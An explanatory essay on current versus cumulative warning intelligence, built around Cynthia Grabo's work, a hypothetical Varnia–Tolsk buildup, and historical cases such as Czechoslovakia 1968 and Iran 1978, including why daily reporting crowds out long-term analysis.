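# Current Intelligence and Cumulative Warning Analysis

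## What current intelligence and warning intelligence are

*Current intelligence* is the daily or near-daily reporting and interpretation of the latest developments abroad for government officials. *Warning intelligence* has the narrower purpose of telling decision-makers in time that a hostile or dangerous development may be coming. Both start from the same incoming reports. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for three decades, disputed many officials' assumption that analysts who do current intelligence well will also provide warning. She argued that signs of danger often arrive in fragmentary reports over weeks or months, and that somebody has to keep these reports and reread them. Grabo was writing about surprise attack, but the same difficulty arises with other dangers that grow in small steps, including the capability of artificial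 intelligence, which increases through many releases that can each look minor.

### Ten reports, read twice

Suppose two neighboring states, Varnia and Tolsk, have quarreled for years over a province on the Tolsk side of a river. An analyst in a third country, an ally of Tolsk, writes a daily bulletin. Over nine weeks, the analyst receives ten reports about Varnia, each on a different day.

| Day | Report | How it looks that morning |
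|---|---|---|
| 3 | The health ministry orders a large stock of blood plasma | A public health item |
| 9 | The army cancels harvest leave for two divisions | Exercise season is near |
| 14 | The railway withdraws 200 flatcars for maintenance | Too dull to print |
| 20 | A traveler mentions fuel drums in a forest near the river | Unconfirmed rumor |
| 26 | Reservists with bridge-building skills receive new registration cards | Paperwork |
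| 31 | Varnia offers talks on the province | The lead story, and a hopeful one |
| 37 | The army opens its annual exercise, closer to the river than last year | A short item |
| 44 | The foreign minister postpones a trip | A line, if there is room |
| 51 | Engineers strengthened two roads to the river in the first week | Six weeks old |
| 58 | The exercise ends on schedule | The situation is quiet |

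A competent bulletin could print three of these items and drop the other seven. A second analyst who compares all ten would notice that the plasma, flatcars, fuel and bridge-builders could all be used to move an army across a river and treat its wounded. The road work was old news on day 51, but it took place in the same week as the plasma order, so someone in Varnia may have made a decision around then. The exercise has ended, but there is no report that the troops are going home.

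The second analyst can fairly say that Varnia is better placed to cross the river than it was nine weeks ago and that an attack has become more likely. The reports don't prove that Varnia will attack, because large exercises also need flatcars and fuel, and the rumor from the forest may be false. But the second analyst can also say that someone needs to find out soon where the plasma went and where the two divisions are. The first analyst had the same ten reports but no reason to ask either question.

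### The working terms

The usual list includes two more kinds of intelligence. *Basic intelligence* consists of slow-changing facts about a country. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, a short 1987 monograph, includes terrain, ports, transport, mobilization procedures and the organization of the armed forces in this category. Without such facts, the second analyst could not say whether 200 flatcars would carry a division or a battalion. *Estimative intelligence* consists of formal judgments about what a foreign state can do and will probably do, often over a long period. Warning is distinguished by its purpose, so it may appear in a current, basic or estimative product. The warning analyst must reach a judgment, positive, negative or qualified, on whether a threat exists that leaders should know about. The answer is usually no, and Grabo likened the routine report to insurance that nobody has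 overlooked a sign.

An *indicator* is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take before acting and list in advance as something to watch for. An *indication* is information suggesting that such a step, or another telling development, is happening. For example, a call-up of reservists can be on the list for years before analysts receive an indication of it, such as a report that reservists in one town have left for their barracks. Almost anything can be an indication, including a photograph, a broadcast, a rumor or the absence of something usual.

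Indications can also be positive, negative, or ambiguous. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, gave the example of Soviet troops massing on the Chinese border. The buildup was a positive indication of preparation for conflict. A lack of any sign of mobilization would probably be a negative one, suggesting that nothing was imminent. A simultaneous offer to negotiate would be ambiguous, because it might be sincere or a way to gain time. Grabo also allowed for "indications of indications." New cards for reservists may mean a coming call-up, and a call-up may mean partial mobilization or refresher training. The cards may also reflect only a change in office procedure.

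*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Thomas Patton's since-declassified CIA article describing the American system from the inside, defines an indicator as a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they are ready for hostilities. Grabo's definition is looser and covers steps that an adversary "should or may" take. The difference matters because the absence of a necessary step is reassuring if analysts could expect to see it, while the absence of an optional step means little. Patton's own examples are closer to optional steps. A list for embassy staff in Moscow included closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which might support a suspicion that civil defense preparations had begun.

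The remaining two terms, tactical and strategic warning, differ in timing. *Tactical warning* comes when an attack is under way or about to start, and it typically reaches a front-line commander through radar or other sensors. *Strategic warning* comes early enough for leaders to choose and carry out countermeasures. In the early 1970s the US military's dictionary tied strategic warning to notice that hostilities might be "imminent," received anywhere from minutes to days or longer beforehand. Grabo thought this unrealistic. An analyst may be able to judge that an attack is probable months before anyone can say that it is near, and leaders who have good evidence of preparations are unlikely to wait until the last days to start making decisions. She defined strategic warning as the recognition that an attack is probable, whenever it may come. She admitted that the border with tactical warning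 is blurred. For example, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of August 20, 1968, and it is unclear whether a warning issued early that afternoon would have been strategic or tactical.

Official usage of "strategic warning" has never been consistent. An internal memorandum, *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), defined it by naming the adversaries: the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China and North Korea. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, surveyed the literature for the US National Intelligence University and found half a dozen ways of distinguishing strategic from tactical warning. Some writers use time, and one range for strategic warning is six months to two years. Others use the breadth of the threat, the resources available to meet it, or the seniority of the person who receives the warning.

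Proctor objects to fixed periods because threats mature at different speeds and because an office can use a fixed period to disclaim responsibility for a problem that falls outside it. A military attack and the response to it may play out over months, while an emerging technology may require leaders to make decisions on research and budgets years in advance. Proctor would drop the two adjectives from the core vocabulary and define warning both as the whole process of finding, following and persuasively communicating threats in time for a response, and as a single explicit message that prompts an informed decision. Grabo's 1987 definition of strategic warning, based on the time that leaders need, avoids the objection to fixed periods, though it still leaves room for disputes over who is responsible for a threat as it draws closer. Proctor follows Grabo in holding that warning does not exist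 until it has reached a policymaker, who must know that it is a warning.

### Where the distinction came from

American agencies began writing indicator lists in about 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. Grabo repeats, without vouching for it, a story that President Truman read the conflicting reports about Soviet plans and asked who was keeping track of all these indications. By early 1949 at least two small groups were doing so, an interagency one under the CIA and another in Army Intelligence. Their informal reports had few readers and probably never reached policymakers. By the spring of 1950 both groups were gravely worried that the Communist states were preparing for aggression somewhere.

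North Korea attacked South Korea on June 25, 1950. Within weeks the Army was chairing a weekly interagency meeting on indications, which officially became the Watch Committee in January 1951. From 1954 the committee had a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, which Patton put at 25 people. He described a round of screening, meetings, drafting and agency comment that ended each Friday with a printed report. Patton admitted the procedure was ponderous, but it gave the agencies practice in reaching joint conclusions. At least once, a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was called together. The committee lasted until March 1975, when a smaller Strategic Warning Staff replaced it.

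Army Intelligence recruited Grabo from the University of Chicago shortly after Pearl Harbor. She specialized in strategic warning from 1949, served as a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, and retired around the end of 1979. She wrote the *Handbook* in her own time because she knew of no earlier attempt to record what analysts had learned about warning. The Defense Intelligence Agency printed it as a classified work in three volumes between 1972 and 1974. Jan Goldman, who taught strategic warning at the Joint Military Intelligence College, later edited the condensed, unclassified version, *Anticipating Surprise*.

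The 2002 book is therefore largely a text of the early 1970s, and its passage on current intelligence matches the *Handbook* almost word for word. In 1972 Grabo generally limited warning intelligence to hostile Communist states' attacks on the United States and its allies, their military action against other countries, and their possible involvement in other developments that affected American security. The 2002 book broadens the scope to hostile states in general and adds terrorism.

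### Grabo's thesis

Grabo wrote that analysts must receive and follow new information promptly, and that even brief delays have contributed to wrong conclusions. But she argued that prompt reading is not enough, and that the best warning usually comes from "a detailed and continuing review of all information" that may bear on the present situation, going back over weeks and months, together with a solid knowledge of the adversary's objectives, doctrines, practices and organization. People who cite the thesis tend to remember the long record and forget the knowledge of the adversary, although old reports are of little use to an analyst who does not know how the country in question prepares for war.

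Grabo summarized her view as "Warning is cumulative, not merely current." The newest report may still be decisive, but often because it fits something received weeks before or confirms a doubtful fragment that the analyst has held for months. By the same reasoning, an event does not lose its value because news of it arrives late. Learning today of a step the adversary took months ago may show that preparations have gone much further than anyone believed.

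*A Watchman for All Seasons*, another declassified CIA article, by Euan Davis, describes the warning analyst as a current analyst with different instructions. Davis imagines a large state, Great Frusina, that threatens a small American ally. The political analyst asks what domestic trouble the Frusinian leaders want to cover up, the economic analyst works out how long the supply effort will take, and the military analyst counts units near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the whole quarrel might be cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and checks on the submarines, the heavy bombers and any art treasures leaving the capital in crates. Davis distinguishes the warning analyst mainly by this question, while Grabo put more weight on the span of evidence and the time to study it. The two views are largely compatible, since Davis also has the warning analyst going back to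 old scraps with no remaining news value. Grabo's view demands more, because a current analyst can take up a new question in an afternoon but needs much longer to reread six months of files.

Grabo allowed one exception, for rare cases in which events erupt so suddenly that warning analysis and current analysis become more or less the same thing. Her example was the Hungarian revolt of 1956. Soviet preparations to suppress it took only a few days, whereas preparations for a planned war might have taken months. Analysts therefore had almost no long record of military preparation to review, and the latest reports were most of the evidence they could have. Patton thought the two kinds of work merged more often, whenever a threat appeared great. Grabo held that most crises have deep roots and that early signs usually appear weeks or months ahead, sometimes years.

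The evidence for this is mainly the experience of Grabo, who was present for nearly all the American cases. That counts for a good deal, but the cases are few. In 1972 she counted only a dozen or so in twenty years that merited study as warning problems, and fewer that she would call classics. She was also looking back on crises that had already happened, and old signs are much easier to pick out once the outcome has shown which ones mattered. "In retrospect, it all looks so clear," she wrote. Analysts seldom go back over scraps of information that piled up and came to nothing, so it is impossible to tell from her cases how often the same patient reading would have raised a false alarm.

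## What a daily report leaves out, and why the latest news can mislead

A daily bulletin has a deadline, limited space and readers who may not all be cleared for the same information, so its writer leaves out most of the intelligence that arrives. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo gave five reasons why a good current intelligence analyst will omit a possible sign of danger: it is too tenuous or conflicts with other reports, it is no longer new, there are too many others like it, it makes a poor story, or it is too secret for the publication.

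### From receipt to publication

Each of these reasons in turn could keep the fuel drums in the forest near Varnia's river out of the bulletin. On day 20 a watch officer, who scans incoming messages, sends the traveler's report to the analyst who writes on Varnia. The analyst has only this unconfirmed sighting, and on day 22 a second traveler reports seeing only timber on the same road, so the analyst decides to wait. On day 33 a forester confirms the drums, but that sighting is two weeks old, and the bulletin's editor wants the latest news on Varnia's offer of talks. By day 40 the analyst has thirty small reports from the border and room for three. On day 45 there is space, but the editor asks what the story is, and nobody knows whose drums they are. On day 47 an aerial photograph shows army trucks beside the drums. Only a few of the bulletin's readers are allowed to know that such photographs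 exist, so the analyst leaves the item out for the fifth time, although the evidence for it is now stronger than before.

Each of these decisions is sensible for a bulletin. Most of what an analyst drops should be left out, and officials would soon stop reading a publication that printed everything. But the five reasons exclude some kinds of news more often than others. A foreign minister's speech is public, recent and easy to summarize, so it usually gets in. Fuel stocks, road repairs and paperwork for reservists seldom do, and a government preparing an attack will try to keep them from being noticed. Readers of the bulletin therefore see more of what a foreign government does in public than of what it does quietly. Grabo's list comes from her experience and not from a count of discarded reports, so it's hard to say how much more.

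Grabo also worried that people would later treat the bulletin as the record of what analysts knew. Investigators reconstructing a crisis often begin with the current publications, and she warned them not to expect "the whole story or the real story" there.

Her extreme case is October 1962. American intelligence discovered Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba on October 15, and President Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22. During that week, the intelligence agencies could not allude to the missiles in any of their usual publications. Kennedy already knew about them, and the ban kept the discovery secret while he decided what to do. But an analyst outside the small group who knew, relying on those publications to interpret some other Soviet move that week, would have lacked the most important fact about Soviet policy. Anyone reading those issues years later would also find no mention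 of the missiles.

### When "situation normal" is right

On most days, a bulletin on a particular danger can truthfully report that the situation is normal. Such reports would usually be right even if their writers had no information. If conditions are normal on 950 days out of 1,000, a writer who reads nothing and prints "situation normal" every morning will be right 95 percent of the time.

Suppose a careful analyst reads everything, recognizes 40 of the 50 abnormal days and raises a false alarm on 60 of the normal ones. This analyst is right on 930 days, or 93 percent, a lower score than the other writer's. But the analyst's alarms are useful. Of the 100 alarms, 40 are real, so an alarm raises the chance that something is wrong from 5 percent to 40 percent. The other writer misses all 50 abnormal days. Counting correct statements hides this difference, because nearly all the statements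 concern days when there was nothing to find. A better test of a "situation normal" judgment is how often the same office prints it when the situation is not normal.

In her 1987 monograph, Grabo rejected the idea that warning analysts should always present the worst case, because they would soon lose all credibility. But she did want them to report some dangers they thought unlikely. She wrote that if analysts had told commanders in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. A bulletin that gives only the most likely reading of events leaves out such a judgment, even though it may be the one readers most need.

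### The quiet before an attack

Many officials have assumed that the evidence of an attack gets better as the attack gets closer. For example, the US national warning estimate of 1966 held that any warning of a Soviet attack would probably come only in the last few hours, if at all. Grabo quoted it in *Strategic Warning*, an article on timing for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. If that assumption is right, the latest news is the best evidence, and the way to prevent surprise is to collect and report intelligence faster.

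Grabo argued that the early preparations for an attack are often easier to detect than the final ones. Large troop movements and the stockpiling of supplies may begin weeks or months before an attack, and they are very hard to hide completely. Once they are nearly finished, the attacker can strike more or less when it chooses. The remaining steps are small, such as staff conferences, inspections, the issue of ammunition and the final orders. Troops can make their last moves to the starting line at night and under radio silence. To detect these steps in time, a government would need something like an agent in the enemy's headquarters who could report quickly.

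As a result, new indications can become scarcer while the danger stays the same or grows. Suppose an army moves two divisions a week to a border for four weeks. Each week's bulletin reports two movements. In the fifth week it has none to report, but eight divisions are now at the border. A daily report is good at describing changes, but the ability to attack depends on everything that has accumulated. Grabo recalled analysts saying that "warning ran out for us" ten days or two weeks before an attack. She wrote that a current publication with little new to print may give the impression that the threat has lessened, and that the analyst may come to believe it too.

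This happened to American analysts in the autumn of 1950, when United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea toward the Chinese border. China had warned on October 3 that it would intervene. As the days passed and no Chinese troops appeared, analysts in Washington grew more convinced that it was too late for China to intervene effectively. In the week before the first contact with Chinese forces on October 26, the interagency warning committee stated that it was increasingly probable that China had decided against open intervention.

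Some attacks come without a lull. In the last week of August 1939, according to Grabo, anyone who had read the newspapers was probably as well qualified as a head of state to judge that war was imminent. A lull also does not mean that an attack is coming, because observers might see the same quiet if the other side had changed its mind. It is more useful to check whether the forces are standing down. If troops go back to barracks, reservists return to work and the army gives back the trucks it took from civilian firms, the danger has fallen. If none of this happens, a quiet week is weak evidence either way.

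### Attack dates that slip

Even a source who knows the attacker's plans will often give the wrong day, because attacks are frequently postponed. Grabo cited a 1969 study of deception and surprise by Barton Whaley. Of 162 attacks with a set date, about 51 percent began on schedule, 44 percent began late and 5 percent began early. The most common reasons for delay were bad weather and administrative problems. Germany, for example, postponed its 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times because of the weather. Whaley gathered his cases to study surprise, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

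Attack dates are easy to change because, once the troops are in position, a commander usually needs to give the order only a few hours ahead. Political leaders may delay the attack to see whether threats will work, and a commander may pick a new day because the enemy seems to have learned the old one.

The German attack on Western Europe in May 1940 is the best-known example. Hitler reportedly postponed it 29 times, often at the last minute. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, was secretly telling the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about the plans. He correctly reported nearly every date, from November 12, 1939, to May 10, 1940, as well as the postponements. By May, so many of the dates he reported had passed without an attack that the Dutch ignored a week's notice of the real one and did not alert their forces. The French had also had several false alarms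 and seem to have disregarded a firm advisory from their own intelligence service on May 9. The Belgians did put their forces on general alert.

Whaley, whom Grabo quoted, found that surprise became more likely as the number of false alerts rose. He thought it ironic that some of these alerts had been accurate when sent, and that sources such as Oster got "undeserved black marks" because the attacker had changed its plans. A reader who checks each day's forecast against the next day's events will tend to mark down accurate sources in the same way.

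A correct warning can also lose its effect if it comes too early. In the first week of October 1969, American analysts began to forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos, because they had seen troops moving there unusually early in the season. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks and then dropped it. Grabo explained that they did so because readers were beginning to question it and its effect was fading, not because they had come to think it was wrong. They renewed the forecast in mid-January after new evidence appeared, and the offensive began in mid-February, four months after the first prediction. By the standards of a daily publication, a warning that remains true week after week is no longer news, just like the old report about the fuel drums.

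Grabo advised analysts to put the most confidence in the judgment that an adversary is preparing to attack. They can be somewhat less confident that the necessary preparations are probably finished, and less confident still about when they will be finished. They should have the least confidence in a forecast of the day of the attack, and she thought they should generally offer a range of dates if they had to forecast the timing at all. But a leader who hears only that an attack is probable may have to keep forces on alert for months, which is expensive and may seem threatening to the other side.

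### Czechoslovakia, May to August 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began reforms that included greater freedom of speech. Soviet leaders worried that the reforms would spread. According to a CIA history (2009), the agency reported on May 9 that Soviet troops in Poland were moving toward the Czechoslovak border. It counted 39 Soviet divisions available for an intervention, but concluded that Moscow was threatening force to make Dubček slow the reforms. In late June, Soviet and allied troops held an exercise inside Czechoslovakia, and thousands of the Soviet soldiers stayed afterward.

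On July 23 the Soviet Union announced a large exercise of its rear services, the troops who supply and transport an army. The army called up reservists and took vehicles from the civilian economy. An August 2 memorandum in CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a booklet of declassified documents, explains why this mattered more than the movements in May. The units near the border in May and June had kept their peacetime organization and lacked the support for long combat, so they were mainly a show of force. The July call-up could supply that support, perhaps enough to double Soviet ground strength in Eastern Europe. The analysts wrote that the Soviet high command appeared to have completed, in about two weeks, the preparations it needed to intervene if the political leaders decided to.

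By then most of the Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia but stopped just outside it. Western observers noticed that the troops had left their route signs standing along the roads into the country. A bulletin could have accurately reported a withdrawal, but the signs suggested that the army wanted to be able to come back.

The news then improved in a series of accurate reports, nearly all of them reassuring. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at Čierna nad Tisou from July 29 to August 1, and on August 3 a wider meeting at Bratislava ended with a joint statement of solidarity. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia. Between August 7 and 9, most members of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, left Moscow for holidays on the Black Sea. On August 10 the Soviet Union announced the end of the rear-services exercise.

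Fear of an invasion fell across the Johnson administration after Bratislava, according to the timeline in the CIA booklet. Grabo described a "letdown" among intelligence analysts, who almost immediately began to put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade. But she wrote that this ability was still increasing. Supplies had kept moving at a high rate, and senior commanders were inspecting the forward units. The Soviet Union also held an air defense exercise from August 11 to 20. The invasion began shortly before midnight on August 20, with about 20 divisions and 250,000 men.

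Grabo thought the agencies had made two errors. They relied too much on short-term warning when their long-term evidence was already excellent, and they put off judging whether the Soviet Union would invade, though they reported clearly that it could. They seemed to expect more specific evidence to appear if an invasion was close. Some officials later blamed intelligence collection, which she thought had been outstanding.

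The CIA history is more favorable to the agencies. It describes the strategic warning that reached Washington that summer as ample, precise and accurate, and notes that nobody withdrew it. There had been no sign that the Soviet forces had stood down. It also concedes that the invasion may have surprised much of the intelligence community. Both can be true, because a warning given in July may still stand in August, but readers who receive a new report every morning are likely to take the latest emphasis as the current judgment. Neither source is neutral, since the CIA was assessing its own record and Grabo was defending a method she had devoted her career to.

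They also differ over what the quiet in August meant. Judging by the military evidence alone, Grabo thought the army might always have planned to invade on August 20, and American analysts might have been wrong to think it was ready on August 1. If so, the quiet was a lull before a scheduled attack. The CIA's analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had really decided at Čierna to give Dubček more time, then reversed that decision within three weeks. In a memorandum of August 21, which the CIA booklet reprints, they suggested that the expense of keeping so large a force mobilized may have pushed the leaders to either use it or disband it.

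If the CIA's analysts were right, nobody could have known in the first week of August that an invasion was coming, because the Politburo had not yet decided. A weaker form of Grabo's criticism still holds, since an analyst could have repeated the warning without claiming to know what the Politburo would do. Grabo called an invasion "a grave danger, if not probable," for as long as the troops remained in place, and the evidence for that judgment was as good on August 10 as on August 2.

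A better warning probably would not have saved Czechoslovakia. Grabo later listed the invasion among the cases where no amount of warning could have changed the military outcome.

### What speed is good for

According to Grabo, some relevant information arrives just too late in nearly every crisis, sometimes because analysts or collectors were slow to see that a lead was worth following. Grabo also wrote in 1987 that current publications and briefings are normally the main way to give officials information that bears on warning, especially while a crisis is developing. Without a quick way to reach officials, an office could not warn them, however complete its long-term record.

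The events of August 1968 also support the case for speed. American reconnaissance satellites then returned their film to earth in canisters. One satellite was in orbit during the crisis, but the United States did not recover its canister until after the invasion. The film showed airfields packed with aircraft and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. The CIA history maintains that other sources had already made the photographs unnecessary. That is true for showing that the Soviets were able to invade, which was clear by the end of July. But the white crosses would have been strong evidence that the army was preparing to do so, and analysts who were waiting for something more specific might have found it there. The missing film also accounts for some of the quiet in August, since reports can drop off because less is being collected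 as well as because less is happening.

On August 18, monitoring stations detected a Soviet military communications blackout across Central Europe. On the morning of August 20, CIA director Richard Helms met with two senior officials, one of whom had seen a wire-service report that Soviet leaders had been called to Moscow for an urgent Politburo meeting. Soviet leaders rarely left their country houses in August. The three men considered the report together with the military alert, which had continued since July, and agreed that an invasion was the most likely explanation.

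Helms took this conclusion to President Johnson the same day. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." He knew, as Helms did not, that the two governments were due to announce arms control talks on August 21, and he assumed the Politburo was meeting to discuss them. That was a reasonable reading of the wire report by itself, but it did not explain why the armies around Czechoslovakia were still on alert.

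## Why daily reporting crowds out warning work

People who have investigated American intelligence have complained for half a century that daily reporting crowds out the rereading of old files, though an office could in principle do both. In 1976 Frank Church's Senate committee found that current intelligence occupied much of the CIA's analytic effort, because officials wanted more coverage of more topics. It warned of "incremental analysis," in which analysts concentrate on the latest information without systematically weighing it against the evidence they already have. Gary Schmitt quotes the passage in *Truth to Power?*, but he doubts that more long-range work would have prevented many surprises.

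The 9/11 Commission also complained that daily reporting left analysts too little time for long research. It traced the problem to the end of the Cold War, when a "university culture" among analysts was giving way to "the culture of the newsroom." But the Church Committee had described much the same problem in the middle of the Cold War, so earlier analysts may never have had as much time for long research as their successors imagine.

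### Deadlines and the size of the in-box

The simplest cause is that the daily bulletin has a deadline and a review of old evidence does not. Suppose the analyst who writes on Varnia sets aside Thursday afternoon to reread the last nine weeks of reports, but at noon the editor asks for a paragraph on the foreign minister's trip. Refusing would leave a gap in the bulletin that everyone would notice in the morning, while postponing the review would probably do no harm, because Varnia is unlikely to attack in any given week. The same choice comes up every Thursday, so the analyst can have a good reason for each delay and still not have reread the reports after six months.

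The volume of new material makes this worse. In *Analysis*, a chapter of its report on the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the presidential WMD Commission (2005) cited a 1994 study of analysts' reading. On average, analysts spent two hours a day scanning 200 to 300 documents, or 24 to 36 seconds on each, just to find reports worth writing about. The commission assumed that the volume had at least doubled since then. It roughly estimated that if analysts also had to connect names, telephone numbers and events across documents, monitoring new data would fill the whole working day, which would leave no time for last month's reports.

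The fullest account of how analysts spend their time is Rob Johnston's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005). Johnston, an anthropologist, began a two-year CIA fellowship four days after the September 11 attacks. He conducted 489 interviews, watched analysts at work, joined in some tasks and ran focus groups. Most of the analysts he interviewed said time was one of their greatest constraints and described a general shift toward short-term questions. One remembered having 60 percent of the working day for long-term products about 15 years earlier, and now had 20 to 25 percent. Another said, "I guess I do most of my real analysis on my own time." A minority disagreed. An analyst on a quiet desk still had perhaps 60 percent of the day for self-chosen work, and one in a tactical office said that current reporting was simply the job.

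Johnston also noticed that analysts in a hurry usually began by reading what their own office had already published on a question, and then went through the current reports. This was quick and kept the office consistent, but it also gave them a ready-made explanation, and they tended to look for new information that fitted it. They were relying on old conclusions instead of going back to the old evidence, as Grabo wanted. If the bulletin on Varnia never mentioned the fuel drums in the forest, an analyst who relies on past issues will not find them.

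Several analysts told Johnston that they knew of formal methods for comparing rival explanations but had no time to use them. Some of their organizations once had separate groups for current reporting and longer studies. One analyst said that little of this separation remained and that "we're all doing current production now."

### What officials ask for

The most prestigious daily product in American intelligence is the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of items for the president and a few senior officials. One analyst told the WMD Commission that an office with nothing in the Brief has nothing to show for its work. Daily writing can crowd out even the daily reading it depends on. Another analyst, who worked on Iraq, had so many requests for current intelligence that he gave up long-term research and then stopped reading his daily in-box. Instead, a junior analyst with no expertise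 on Iraq's weapons picked out the reports that seemed interesting. The commission called this case unusually dramatic.

The format of the Brief also affected what analysts worked on. Technical assessments of weapons were often too long for it, and briefers without technical training found them hard to discuss with the president. Some of these papers reached senior officials by other routes. But they usually didn't appear in the Brief, and the commission thought this probably suggested to analysts that their leaders valued such work less.

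Researchers at the Brookings Institution heard similar complaints when they interviewed current and former policymakers, analysts and managers. According to Brookings' *The U.S. Intelligence Community and Foreign Policy* (2009), President George W. Bush gave the Brief more importance than any president before him, and so unintentionally drew analysts away from deeper research and toward the latest striking report from a secret source.

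The same pressure exists in Canada too. In *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence Culture*, John Gilmour recalls from his time in Canadian national security that officials at the center of government asked what was happening or had just happened, but rarely, if ever, what could happen at the strategic level. He calls this "the tyranny of current intelligence," a phrase he borrows from the American scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon. He also repeats a remark by Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director in 1981, who was trying to draw up a five-year plan for the agency. Inman said that immediate problems got 99 percent of the available attention.

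Still, officials may not all want daily news as much as analysts suppose. The managers Johnston interviewed disagreed about what officials wanted. One said that officials never complained about the daily products and probably had no time for longer ones. Another said that officials liked the bigger pieces because they gave context. A third thought officials mainly wanted to avoid surprise and did not care which kind of product helped them do it. Some of the demand for daily items may therefore come from managers guessing what officials want.

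### Careers

Analysts also believed that writing daily items was the way to get promoted. One told Johnston that a 12-page paper written on an analyst's own initiative would earn less recognition than a colleague's single paragraph with two bullet points in a daily brief. In another group, a "team award" of $5,000 went to the person who had published the most. The WMD Commission found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they produced rather than for the depth of their work.

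Managers can count articles easily, but judging their quality takes time and knowledge. Judging analysts by article counts puts warning work at a particular disadvantage. An analyst who spends a month on the old files and concludes that Varnia is not preparing to attack may have done excellent work but has little to publish. If the analyst does warn and the government acts in time, the attack may never come, and nobody can be sure the warning was right.

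The interviews record what analysts believed about promotion. Checking whether they were right would require comparing the careers of analysts who wrote many short items with those of analysts who wrote a few long ones. But the belief can affect their work even if it is wrong, because analysts decide what to write before they know who will be promoted.

### When a crisis begins

Analysts have the least time to read the long record during a crisis, when it is most useful. Grabo wrote, from experience rather than a count, that it was "by no means unusual" for the number of items needing an analyst's attention to increase tenfold. If an analyst normally handles 30 items a day and spends ten minutes on each, the work takes five hours. A tenfold increase would bring it to 50 hours. An agency can bring in more people, but they will not remember what the regular analyst read months earlier.

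The analyst's superiors also want more briefings during a crisis. Grabo described nearly exhausted analysts who remembered related reports, or knew what research was needed, but lacked the time or energy to follow up. They might not even learn that a colleague elsewhere had already done the work. She wrote that in the summer of 1968, several pieces of information that bore directly on Soviet intentions toward Czechoslovakia apparently never reached senior intelligence officials. She blamed this partly on the volume of material, though she thought errors of judgment probably mattered more.

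In the months before the Cuban missile crisis, the separation between groups of analysts was an obstacle to warning, as was lack of time. From early 1962 perceptive analysts noticed odd features of Soviet behavior, but those who covered the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from those who covered Latin America almost until the discovery of the missiles in October. The Soviet Union seemed to expect a settlement over Berlin that year, and few people asked whether this had anything to do with Cuba. Grabo added that the Latin America group rushed through much of its research on likely Soviet military sites in Cuba in the week between the discovery and President Kennedy's speech. More time earlier in the year would have helped that group, but it would also have needed the Berlin group's files.

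### Iran in 1978

On January 9, 1978, security forces in the Iranian city of Qom killed people protesting against the government of the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. Shiite Muslims hold a mourning ceremony on the fortieth day after a death, and on February 18 mourning for those killed in Qom turned into riots in Tabriz, where more people died. Forty days later, people protested in Yazd. In September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran, and in the autumn oil workers went on strike. The Shah left the country on January 16, 1979, and never returned.

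A daily bulletin could report each riot in Iran as a disturbance that the authorities had put down. Someone who compared the reports would have seen that protests kept recurring in different cities and were getting larger. American intelligence agencies were slow to conclude that the Shah might fall. In an August 1978 assessment, the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a prerevolutionary situation. In late September, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to remain actively in power for the next ten years. The agencies worked that year on a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint forecast, but never finished it.

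Staff of the House intelligence committee reviewed the failure in January 1979 and blamed officials as well as analysts. They found that long-standing American support for the Shah had discouraged collecting intelligence on his opponents and had made officials less interested in analysis of his position.

The CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis for a separate review covering mid-1977 to November 7, 1978. Jervis compared the information available to analysts with what they had written. He found that the agency had only a handful of people on Iran and that most of their political writing consisted of short accounts of recent events. They seldom reassessed the Shah's position as a whole.

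Jervis also identified a belief that daily reporting was unlikely to correct. The analysts assumed that the Shah would use all the force he had if his rule were in real danger. Because he had not done so, they inferred that the danger was not yet serious. Each day without a full crackdown seemed to support this view, and only the Shah's fall could clearly disprove it. Jervis thought it was not unreasonable to expect the Shah to survive, given the information the analysts had. But they held the view too confidently and had not examined their reasons for it.

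Iran is therefore mixed evidence that daily reporting crowds out warning work. The steady production of short items left little time for reassessment. But the August 1978 assessment was a longer paper, and in a CIA study of about 60 pages a year earlier, analysts had also expected the Shah to remain in power. More time does not help much if analysts use it to write longer papers based on the same assumption.

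Something similar happened before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Jack Davis reviewed several inquiries into warning failures in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002). He reported that, for a year, analysts had repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. So many analysts shared this assumption that they rarely examined it.

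### The case for the daily product

Nearly all the evidence for crowding out comes from interviews and inquiries into failures. None of these studies compared offices with heavy and light daily duties to see which gave better warning. Johnston acknowledged that he had no comparable data from before September 11, that many of the people he interviewed were angry, and that he came to sympathize with them. He also relied on written notes rather than recordings. People in many occupations would say they have too little time to think, and even if they are right, their work may not be worse for it.

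Another weakness of inquiries is that they usually begin after something has gone wrong. Jack Davis observed that neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings. An investigator can find an overworked analyst behind a failure, but equally overworked analysts may have been behind successes that nobody investigated.

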